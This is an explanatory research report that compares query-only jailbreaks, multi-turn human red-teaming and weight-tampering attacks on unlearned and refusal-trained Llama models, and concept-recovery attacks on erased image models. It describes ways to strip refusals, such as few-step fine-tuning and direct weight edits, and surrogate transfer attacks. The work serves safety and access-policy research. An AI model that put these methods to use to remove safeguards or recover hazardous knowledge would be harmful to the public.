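# Whether restricting access to model weights protects safety training

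## Safety training, model weights and the kinds of access an attacker can have

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have two common ways to keep a model from doing harm. One is to train it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, or to stop drawing certain images. The other is to keep the model on the developer's own computers, so that people can use it through a website or an app but cannot download it. Some developers rely on training alone and publish the model for anyone to copy. Many do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each measure contributes. Much of the safety may come from preventing downloads if training only hides an ability, but preventing them may add very little if well-chosen questions can get past the training.

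### What training changes in a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn their input into numbers and pass them through many layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and alter the model. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them, because people keep local copies and repost them elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors. Weights can also be stolen or leaked, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft.

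A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from a long main training run on a vast body of text. Safety training comes afterwards and makes the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise avoid harmful output. It is also called safety fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on additional data. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Concept erasure is unlearning meant to stop an image model from drawing a particular thing, such as an object or a painter's style.

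Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model can do. If $W_0$ stands for the weights before safety training and $\Delta W$ for the adjustment, the finished model has weights $W_0 + \Delta W$. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what such adjustments do by training models on artificial tasks. They found that fine-tuning generally made small, localised changes that barely altered the underlying capabilities, and they called for other methods that could delete unsafe capabilities.

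*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that $\Delta W$, the change safety training makes to the weights, had a larger effect on unsafe inputs than on safe ones. When the researchers scaled up this change, using weights $W_0 + \alpha \Delta W$ with $\alpha$ greater than 1, a weakly trained model became better at resisting jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards), and its performance on safe inputs held up. The measurement covered a single layer, so it does not show how the effect travels through the rest of the network, but it is consistent with safety training being a fairly small change to the model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a study of one common training method, summarizes earlier work that also supports this view. According to that summary, aligned models differ from their predecessors mainly in the first few words or word-pieces of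 a reply, and removing about 3% of the parameters, if they are the right ones, can undo the training.

### Suppression and removal

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural suppression as blocking an output while leaving the influence behind it potentially recoverable. Removal is more demanding, and its strictest standard is exact unlearning, in which the altered weights follow the same statistical distribution as weights from a fresh training run without the unwanted data. Matching a retrained model's answers on a set of test questions does not meet this standard.

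Hardly anyone can apply the standard to a large model. Retraining is what unlearning tries to avoid in the first place, and a dangerous skill may derive from records that nobody can identify. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, so there is no labelled compartment to empty. Most unlearning methods instead adjust the weights to make a sum like this one small:

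$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

In the simplest method, gradient ascent, $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted material. $L_r$ falls as the model does better on everything it should keep. $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The multipliers set how much each term counts.

A model can satisfy this summed objective without losing the knowledge, by learning to fail whenever the topic comes up. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that this is roughly what happens. In one set of experiments, a model's internal signals for "forgotten" questions formed a cluster after unlearning, well apart from the signals for questions it had never seen. A model that had lost the material should not have been able to tell the two groups apart. When the experimenters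 put a forgotten question next to an ordinary one, the model got worse at the ordinary one too, so the unwanted topic seems to trigger feigned ignorance.

Image models raise the same problem. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between steering a model away from a concept and destroying its ability to produce it. Some erasure methods edit only the layers through which the text prompt guides the image, which leaves much of the model's drawing ability in place. Others reduce the likelihood of the concept itself, which usually does more damage to unrelated images.

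Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be good enough for many commercial uses, as long as the model does not reproduce the material under expected conditions. This is reasonable for a model that people can use only through a service, where the developer has some control over those conditions, but much harder to defend for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

### The ladder of access

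People can have different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, a user sends text and gets text or an image back, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the requests. An attacker with this access can try many inputs and learn from the replies. The developer can add a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block or redirect them.

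Some services return token probabilities as well as the reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities help an attacker because they can show that a small change of wording has made the forbidden answer more likely, even if the model still refuses. They are useful but not essential. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) covers attacks that use a model's scores and attacks that use only its final decision, and recent methods typically fool a model in fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure comes from models that sort inputs into categories, however, and may not apply to getting a model to write a long harmful answer.

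A fine-tuning service goes further by letting the customer influence the model's weights without receiving them. The customer supplies training data, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on it. OpenAI offered GPT-5 this way in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A user has the most access when they have the full weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. They can then read all of the model's internal activations, retrain it and run it without the developer's classifier.

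*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access for outside auditors, who can run any procedure they like on a model that stays on the developer's machines. According to the paper, this allows every kind of attack and internal analysis that the full weights allow, and rules out only copying the model. A person with a copy can also work unobserved for as long as they like, and no one can cut them off.

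### What an attacker sees, changes and sends

Security researchers usually describe access with two terms from software testing. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, while in a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's internals. "Grey-box" describes access in between, such as access to probabilities. These terms are useful, but they don't distinguish between what the attacker can see while preparing the attack, what the attacker can change, and what the attacker finally sends to the target.

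NIST's taxonomy distinguishes control over a model's parameters from knowledge of them, and notes that this knowledge may be crucial to an attacker who cannot modify anything. Knowing the weights helps because it lets an attacker calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate this by trial and error.

An attacker can do the calculation without the target's own weights. They can work out an input on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights they have, and send the result to the target as ordinary text. Sometimes the input works on both models. According to NIST, how well such attacks transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. An attacker can get a surrogate without much difficulty, either by downloading a published model or by distillation, which means training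 one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that published models may help malicious users find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Attacks that use surrogate models don't fit neatly under the usual labels, "black-box" and "white-box". *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists surrogate models under black-box attacks, but its white-box category includes strings that are computed from one model's internals and then transfer to other models. Both choices are defensible, because the first label describes what reached the target and the second describes how the attacker prepared it. The table below separates the two.

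| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | What the target receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | The target's replies, perhaps with probabilities | Nothing | Text or images |
| Attack by way of a surrogate | The whole inside of a similar model | At most the surrogate | Text or images |
| Misuse of a fine-tuning service | The target's replies before and after training | The target's weights, indirectly | Training data, then ordinary requests |
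| Attack with the target's weights in hand | The whole inside of the target | Anything | Any input, including signals inserted between layers |

The clearest way to classify attacks is by the access they need to the target model. A query-only attack sends inputs to the target and reads its outputs, even if the attacker first studied the internals of a surrogate model. A weight-access attack reads or changes the target's weights or internal signals. Access through a fine-tuning service falls between the two. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects them from direct inspection, but an attacker can still study related models whose weights are published.

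### Measuring what an attack brings back

A bare success rate says little about whether training hid an ability or removed it. A more telling figure is the recovered share, the part of a suppressed ability that an attack brings back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{score after safety training}}{\text{score before safety training} - \text{score after safety training}}$$

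Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly. Its score falls to 30% after unlearning and rises to 70% after an attack. The attack has recovered 40 of the 50 points lost to unlearning, so the recovered share is 80%. A share of 0% means the attack recovered none of the lost ability, and a share of about 100% means the ability is fully restored.

Some attacks that insert signals directly into the model are so strong that they can make it produce facts it never learned, according to work that Ren and colleagues review. A high score then reflects what the attacker put in. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* by using only attacks that have to work for any question, since such an attack cannot insert one particular answer. The counterpart for refusals is a universal jailbreak,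 a single method that makes a model answer a wide range of requests it was trained to refuse.

A low share of successful attacks can also mislead. Che and colleagues stress that testing with inputs alone gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because no one can search all inputs. There are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Hong and colleagues found that measured success also varied with the helper model the attacker used and the instructions given to the automated judge, so a difference of a few points between two papers may come from the test set-up alone.

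### Two claims about secret weights

One view is that keeping weights secret adds little safety, because attackers can get around safety training with queries alone. Attacks that use surrogate models give this view some support. So does an experiment that Ren and colleagues report, in which optimised inputs recovered, without access to the model's parameters, 54% of the knowledge an unlearning method had targeted. On this view, keeping the weights private mostly protects the developer's business.

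The opposing view is that keeping weights secret adds a lot of protection, because the worst attacks require access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says safeguards are relatively easy to remove once weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which safety training was removed from a published 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. It also notes that customers have removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, but considers the problem far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, once the weights are public.

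On the second view, private weights matter mainly because they make structured access possible. Structured access means letting people use a model under rules the developer enforces, instead of releasing it. The developer can monitor use, cut off people who break the rules and withdraw the model altogether. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents this control as the main attraction of structured access.

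People who hold the two views often mean different things by meaningful protection. It can mean that an attack is less likely to succeed. It can also mean that success takes more money, skill or time, which stops a casual user but may only delay a determined group. Or it can mean that the developer can notice an attack and fix the weakness. An attack might be no less likely to succeed against a service than against a published model, but the service could still be safer in this last sense because its operator can fix the weakness for every user at once, while people who have downloaded a model need never install the update.

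## Llama 3 models trained to forget or refuse, attacked with and without changes to their weights

Comparing query-only and weight-access attacks fairly requires running both against the same models and scoring them on the same test. Che and colleagues came closest to doing this. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with about 8 billion weights that Meta published in 2024. They kept eight snapshots from each training run and added one model that the developers of one method had already released, for a total of 65 models. To test refusal, they used nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight that refuse harmful requests and one that complies with them. They then ran 11 attacks, five that changed only the text a model received and six that tampered with its weights or internal signals.

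### The biology test and the unlearning score

The unlearned models were tested on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. The original Llama model scored 0.70.

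A model can fall to 0.25 because it has lost the biology or because it can no longer answer anything properly. Che and colleagues therefore computed an unlearning score that subtracts any loss of general usefulness:

$$S = \frac{(B_0 - B_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{B_0 - 0.25}$$

$B_0$ and $B_1$ are the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ are its usefulness at the same two points. Half of the usefulness figure comes from MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and a quarter comes from each of two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A model scores 1 if its accuracy on hazardous biology drops to chance and it loses no usefulness, and the original model scores 0. With the best of the eight methods, biology accuracy fell by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01, so the score was 0.43 divided by 0.45, or 0.96.

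The methods all train the finished model further on hazardous biology papers and on text it should still handle well, so they say nothing about filtering the main training data. They interfere with the model in different places:

- GradDiff makes the model's predictions worse on the hazardous papers and keeps them good elsewhere.
- RMU scrambles the model's internal signals when hazardous text comes in. RMU+LAT does the same while a simulated attacker disturbs those signals during training.
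- RepNoise pushes the signals for hazardous text towards random noise.
- Representation rerouting (RR) turns the signals in a direction unrelated to their original one.
- PB&J filters the signals in a way that hurts the unwanted subject most and other subjects least.
- ELM trains the model to answer like someone who doesn't know the field.
- TAR rehearses the attack. In each round of training a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and TAR then adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning achieves less.

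### How much knowledge came back

The table gives biology accuracy for each method's best snapshot, the one with the highest unlearning score. Every recovered share is calculated with 0.70 as the starting point.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by text | Recovered by tampering | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.00 |
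| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% | 0.09 |

Tampering with the weights recovered far more of the lost accuracy than text attacks did. Across the eight methods, the median recovery was about 86% for the best tampering attack and under 5% for the best text attack. For RR, the figures were about 91% and about 5%. ELM was the least resistant to text attacks, which recovered 30% of its lost accuracy, and tampering raised its score slightly above the original model's.

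Small differences in the text column mean little because the accuracies have only two decimal places, and rounding alone can shift a recovered share by two or three points. The best text attack also raised the untouched model's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75, which suggests that some of the gain on unlearned models came from better prompting rather than recovered knowledge.

TAR was an apparent exception. Tampering recovered only 19% of the knowledge, partly because TAR had badly damaged the model. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluent sentences. GradDiff damaged the model's writing almost as much, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, but tampering still recovered 93% of the knowledge.

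Most of the recovery came from fine-tuning, and it took very little training. Che and colleagues say in their main text that every fine-tuning run took 16 steps or fewer, although their appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. They report that fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that had kept the model useful. A single step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those papers did not contain the hazardous material, and a model learns hardly anything new in one step, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

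Fine-tuning, which requires access to the weights, was more effective than the text attacks and usually took less computing. Most of the fine-tuning attacks needed 16 or fewer runs of the model, while the text attacks, apart from a handwritten prompt, needed between about 600 and 25,600.

Che and colleagues also compared the best fine-tuning result with the best text attack on each of the 65 models, and fine-tuning did as well or better on 64. It also matched or beat a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. Co-authors outside the institute could not see that attack. These counts make the evidence look broader than it is, because nearly all the models are snapshots from the same eight training runs, but they still make it unlikely that the result depends on one lucky choice of snapshot.

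### Text attacks that need the weights

For these attacks, the text column probably overstates what someone without the weights would have recovered. The two most effective of the five text attacks compute their wording from a model's weights, and a third relies on token probabilities. Only the handwritten prompt and an attack in which a helper model keeps revising the wording would work through an ordinary chat window.

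Other features of the experiment, by contrast, put text attacks at a disadvantage. Every attack had to work for any question, whereas someone who cares about one question can tailor a prompt to it. This rule hinders fine-tuning much less, since altered weights affect every answer anyway. The attacks also consisted of a single message, with no chance to follow up on a partial reply.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested the two kinds of text attack separately against five unlearning methods, using Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, another small published model. They used three attacks on each unlearned model. One computes its text from the target's weights, and the other two use only the target's replies, one of them over several turns of conversation. Two of the unlearning methods, RMU and ELM, are described above. The others are NPO and its simplified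 form SimNPO, which train a model to treat the unwanted answers as bad ones, and OrthoGrad, which is designed to unlearn without disturbing what the model should keep.

The table shows the recovered shares that follow from their biology scores. Where an attack lowered the score, the table shows 0%.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3-8B, text computed from weights | Llama-3-8B, best query-only attack | Zephyr-7B, text computed from weights | Zephyr-7B, best query-only attack |
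|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7% | 2% | 14% | 0% |
| ELM | 44% | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| NPO | 62% | 0% | 65% | 5% |
| SimNPO | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OrthoGrad | 84% | 0% | 47% | 0% |

On Llama-3-8B, attackers who could read the weights recovered up to 84% of the lost accuracy without changing them. The query-only attacks recovered almost nothing. Keeping the weights secret therefore seems to matter even against attackers who only send the model text. It would matter less if text developed on a surrogate model also worked on the private one, which this experiment did not test.

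ELM on Zephyr-7B is an exception. The multi-turn attack recovered 70% there, more than the attack that used the weights, and an even simpler query-only test raised the model's score to 0.56, recovering 74%. Query-only attacks recovered nothing when the same method was used on Llama-3-8B. A developer could not have predicted this difference from knowing which method was used, and it shows that keeping weights private does not make up for weak unlearning. Results on the computer-security questions followed a similar but weaker pattern, and query-only attacks recovered something in a few more cases. The original models scored only 0.42 to 0.44 on those questions, so there was less knowledge to lose or regain.

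The zeros should be treated with caution, because the extra conversation in the query-only attacks seems to have disrupted the models' answers, and a model may fail a multiple-choice test for that reason while still containing the knowledge. After these attacks, every unlearned version of Llama-3-8B scored within about one point of the 25% expected from guessing, including ELM, which had scored 33% before. RMU's apparent strength on Llama-3-8B has a similar explanation to TAR's. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones, and the RMU model answered 26 correctly, compared with all 100 for the original model.

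In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found no method that achieves exact unlearning. They conclude that jailbreak prompts are enough for casual extraction of hazardous knowledge, but that determined extraction from an unlearned model requires full access. An older experiment with human attackers suggests that full access is not always necessary for determined extraction.

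### Human testers in long conversations

In 2024 the company Scale AI had people carry out the attack. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same base model that Che and colleagues used. They rewrote 43 WMDP-Bio questions to have free-form answers and hired experienced testers to draw out the answers through a chat window. The testers could not see the weights or token probabilities, but they could converse for as long as they liked. The team stopped the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work.

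The testers' success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best of six automated attacks, a difference of about 17 of the 43 questions. It was 25.6 points, or 11 questions, higher than that of all six combined, even though two of the six used the model's weights to compute their text. Of the successful conversations, 86% took more than one turn. A determined group with only query access could therefore recover knowledge that training had suppressed, much of which single-message tests had missed.

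The result does not show that human attackers can match fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared only text-based attacks and left out any that change a model's internals. Their success rate counts answers drawn from the unlearned model without comparing them with what the original model knew, so it doesn't measure the share of knowledge recovered. The testers succeeded less often against this model than against any of the refusal-trained models in the same study, where their lowest success rate was 51.7%. They had no technical background in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that domain experts would have done better.

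The effort involved is also hard to compare with Che and colleagues' figures. A successful conversation took 20.5 minutes on average, not counting failed attempts. Fine-tuning the weights once lets an attacker ask anything afterward, while an attacker in a chat window has to start again with each question, although they may want only one or two answers.

Li and colleagues wanted to include Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, but its developers had not yet released the code. Diamant and colleagues later ran it against RMU on Llama-3-8B and recovered nothing. The two teams used different RMU settings and different kinds of questions, so human skill alone may not explain the difference in their results. Still, the difference shows that one failed automated conversation is poor evidence that a model has no knowledge left to recover.

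### Refusal gives way more easily to conversation

Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Che and colleagues used an automated grader to measure how far each of their nine refusal models complied with harmful requests. Again, fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on eight of the nine. The exception was the version trained to comply, which had little refusal to remove.

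The gap closed when the models were tested with a stronger text attack called Cascade, a private method from the testing company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning and the other tampering attacks did not generally produce more harmful answers than Cascade did. Nine models are too few for a precise comparison, but this clearly differs from the unlearning results, where fine-tuning was the most effective attack in almost every case.

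The Scale testers provide better numbers on the same point. They worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of refusal, with at most 30 minutes for each attempt. Three of the defences they attacked, RR, LAT and DeRTa, are also among Che and colleagues' refusal models. RR and LAT use the internal-signal techniques described above to block harmful answers. DeRTa trains a model to break off and refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

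| Defence on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best text computed from weights | Any of six automated attacks | Human conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.9% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 2.9% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Human testers without access to the weights did far better than automated attacks that had access but only produced text. Part of the difference comes from the set-up. The human testers had several turns and could adjust the randomness of the replies, while the automated attacks had one message and a fixed computing budget. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. Even so, the gap between 3% and more than 50% is too large for a few settings to explain.

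The Scale testers also attacked Cygnet, a model whose weights the company Gray Swan AI kept private. Its developers had recorded no successful text attacks in their own tests. Working through Gray Swan's API, the Scale testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, so keeping the weights private had not made the model's refusals robust. However, the testers faced no separate input or output classifier and no limit on queries within the allotted time, so the experiment measured the model's training more than the protections a service could add.

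Tampering still has a wider reach and is more convenient than attacks that leave the weights unchanged. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 published models, including refusal versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with RR, LAT and TAR. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and counted only results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. The most effective attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score reflects how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complied, so it can't be compared directly with the human testers' success rates.

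The refusal version of TAR failed once Hossain and colleagues searched for the most effective attack settings. This suggests that the small set of attacks in Che and colleagues' study may have made TAR look more robust than it is.

An attacker who can change the weights of a model trained to refuse can make it answer everything after one round of tampering, while someone who can only converse with the model can still get many of the same answers one at a time. The difference in effort would matter a great deal to someone who wanted thousands of harmful replies, but much less to someone with a single question and an afternoon to work on it.

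### How the effect changes with model size

All of these direct comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which contain far less knowledge than the models that companies now keep private. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's size affects the dangerous capability gained by removing refusal. For Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, as an estimate of the model's knowledge, and compliance, the share of openly dangerous biology requests that the model answered. They multiplied the two to estimate the model's effective dangerous capability, and defined the safety gap as the increase in this product when someone removes the refusal.

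The table shows what happened when they removed it by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples.

| Llama 3 model | Biology accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.57 | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
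| 405 billion | 0.85 | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The product after fine-tuning doubles from the smallest model to the largest. About half of the increase comes from greater knowledge and half from higher compliance. Removing the refusal changed biology accuracy by at most 0.01, so refusal training had left the knowledge intact. The unlearning methods had at least lowered the test score before an attacker restored it.

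Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size, although it dips from 0.53 at 8 billion weights to 0.49 at 70 billion. The dip occurs because the 70-billion model complied with 18% of the requests before anyone tampered with it. The method of removing refusal matters about as much as size. Editing the weights without any training brought the 8-billion model to 98% compliance and a product of 0.73, which is more than the 405-billion model reached after fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues could not get that method to work well on their largest model, so their results don't show what it could have achieved there.

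Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples with only safe replies raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from 0% to 86%. Fine-tuning attacks meant to remove refusals made answers to harmless trivia questions noticeably worse, especially in the smaller models, but the direct edit to the weights did not.

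The same broad trend held in Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, except in the smallest model, which has half a billion weights. That model already complied with 74% of the dangerous requests, and fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered this to 51%. It had so little refusal to remove that the training mostly damaged it. In the largest model, which has 72 billion weights, fine-tuning raised compliance from 21% to 92%, and the direct edit raised it to 98%. Weight access therefore helps an attacker most with models that are both knowledgeable and well trained to refuse, which is the combination developers aim for in their best models.

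The product is a rough measure because it combines willingness to answer dangerous requests with knowledge shown on harmless multiple-choice questions, and a model may be worse at giving working instructions than at choosing between four options. The "before" figures come from plain requests that made no attempt at persuasion. The safety gap therefore compares someone who has the weights with an ordinary user, and it would be smaller if the ordinary user were replaced by a skilled attacker in a chat window. The Scale testers got answers to more than half of their harmful requests from 8-billion-weight models with stronger refusal training than the ones in this table. None of these studies ran the same matched comparison between patient human testers and fine-tuning on a model with 70 billion or more weights.

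## Image models with erased concepts

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used image models to test whether an attacker could prepare on a public model and then attack a private relative of it, which the experiments on unlearned Llama models did not test. They took versions of a public model from which certain objects had been erased and tried to bring those objects back, preparing some attacks on the erased model itself and others on the public original.

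### From noise and a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its words. At each step the main network takes in the noisy picture and the embeddings, and estimates which part of the picture is noise. In the version of the procedure that Weng and colleagues use, one step looks like this:

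$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture with $t$ steps to go, $c$ is the embedded prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Each step uses that estimate to predict the clean picture, $\hat{x}_0$, then adds back slightly less noise than before. The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportion of picture to noise at each step. The picture is finished after 50 steps in this benchmark.

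No step is random, so the procedure can also run approximately in reverse. Image-editing software uses this to find the noise that would have produced an existing picture, then generates an altered version from that noise.

The prompt acts on the picture mainly through cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture draws on the words most relevant to it. Many erasure methods change these layers. Weng and colleagues tested three:

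- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model to steer away from an object when the prompt names it.
- UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates a single change to the cross-attention layers that breaks the connection between the name and the object, with no rounds of training.
- Receler fine-tunes a small number of weights and rehearses attacks, by including prompts optimised to bring the object back.

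ESD shows most clearly how erasure separates a word from its image. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the training target, which Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, give in a form equivalent to this:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0(x_t,\varnothing) - \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t,c) - \epsilon_0(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt, and $c$ now stands for the object's name. The difference in brackets is how much the name changes the original model's output. The minus sign reverses that change, and the multiplier $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reversal. Nothing in this target depends on what the model does when the name is absent, so the model may still be able to draw the object if some other input replaces the name.

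### Ten objects and eight ways to ask for them

Weng and colleagues erased ten everyday things, including airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights are public. For each one, they generated 150 pictures from five short prompts, with 30 random starting points each. An object detector then counted how many pictures still contained the erased object. Without erasure, it found the object in 96.1% of pictures.

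The table gives the rate for each kind of input, with the recovered share in brackets, counted from the plain-prompt rate.

| Input to the erased model | Prepared with the erased weights? | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | No | 66.7% (58%) | 36.9% (24%) | 14.8% (0%) |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | Yes | 91.1% (93%) | 90.4% (93%) | 56.0% (51%) |
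| Embedding learned on the public original | No | 41.2% (21%) | 35.7% (22%) | 12.4% (0%) |
| The same, learned from slightly noisy pictures | No | 74.0% (68%) | 54.2% (46%) | 15.1% (0%) |
| Picture encoded with the erased model | Yes | 92.9% (95%) | 94.9% (98%) | 94.4% (98%) |
| Picture encoded with the public original | No | 57.3% (44%) | 95.2% (99%) | 79.0% (79%) |
| Picture encoded with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No | 89.9% (91%) | 78.1% (77%) | 90.5% (93%) |

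Adversarial prompts are ordinary text, worded to evoke the object despite the erasure. They recovered more than half of what ESD had suppressed and about a quarter of what UCE had. Receler's rehearsal seems to have worked on average, although results varied a lot between objects. Adversarial prompts never brought back cats, deer or horses, but they raised the rate for automobiles from 50.7% to 78.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they look so different from one another.

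A learned embedding replaces a word with numbers fitted to an example picture. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) points out that this gives an attacker a larger space to search than prompts do, because the embedding can take values that no real word has. When Weng and colleagues fitted the embedding on the erased model, they recovered 93% of what ESD and UCE had suppressed and half of what Receler had. This is good evidence that the models could still draw the objects, because an embedding's several hundred numbers are far too few to hold finished pictures and each picture started from fresh random noise.

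When the team prepared the same attack on the public original model, the recovered share fell to about a fifth for ESD and UCE and to zero for Receler, so keeping the weights secret would have made a large difference here. The difference shrank when they added slight noise to the example pictures, which raised the share to 68% for ESD and 46% for UCE.

The encoded pictures brought the objects back most often, but these figures are weaker evidence of retained knowledge. An encoded picture of a horse already contains the horse, and the model may do little more than undo the encoding. The rates in the table also come from an empty prompt, which has no object name to trigger the erasure. When the prompt named the object, the rate with the erased weights fell from 92.9% to 57.5% for ESD and from 94.4% to 59.7% for Receler, as one would expect if erasure works mostly through the object's name.

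UCE's results fit this explanation. With an empty prompt, encoding the picture on the public original model worked as well as encoding it on the erased model. UCE changes only how the model responds to text, so the two models probably behave almost identically without any. When the prompt named the object, the rate was 91.2% with the erased model and 34.7% with the original.

### A public relative as a stand-in

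The public original was a usable surrogate in most of these tests. Weng and colleagues also encoded pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model related to the erased one, and recovered the erased concepts at rates between 77% and 93%. They argue that a mismatched surrogate can work better than the original because it produces starting noise unlike anything the erased model learned to suppress. Their figures support this for ESD and Receler but not for UCE, where the rate was 78.1% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 95.2% with the original.

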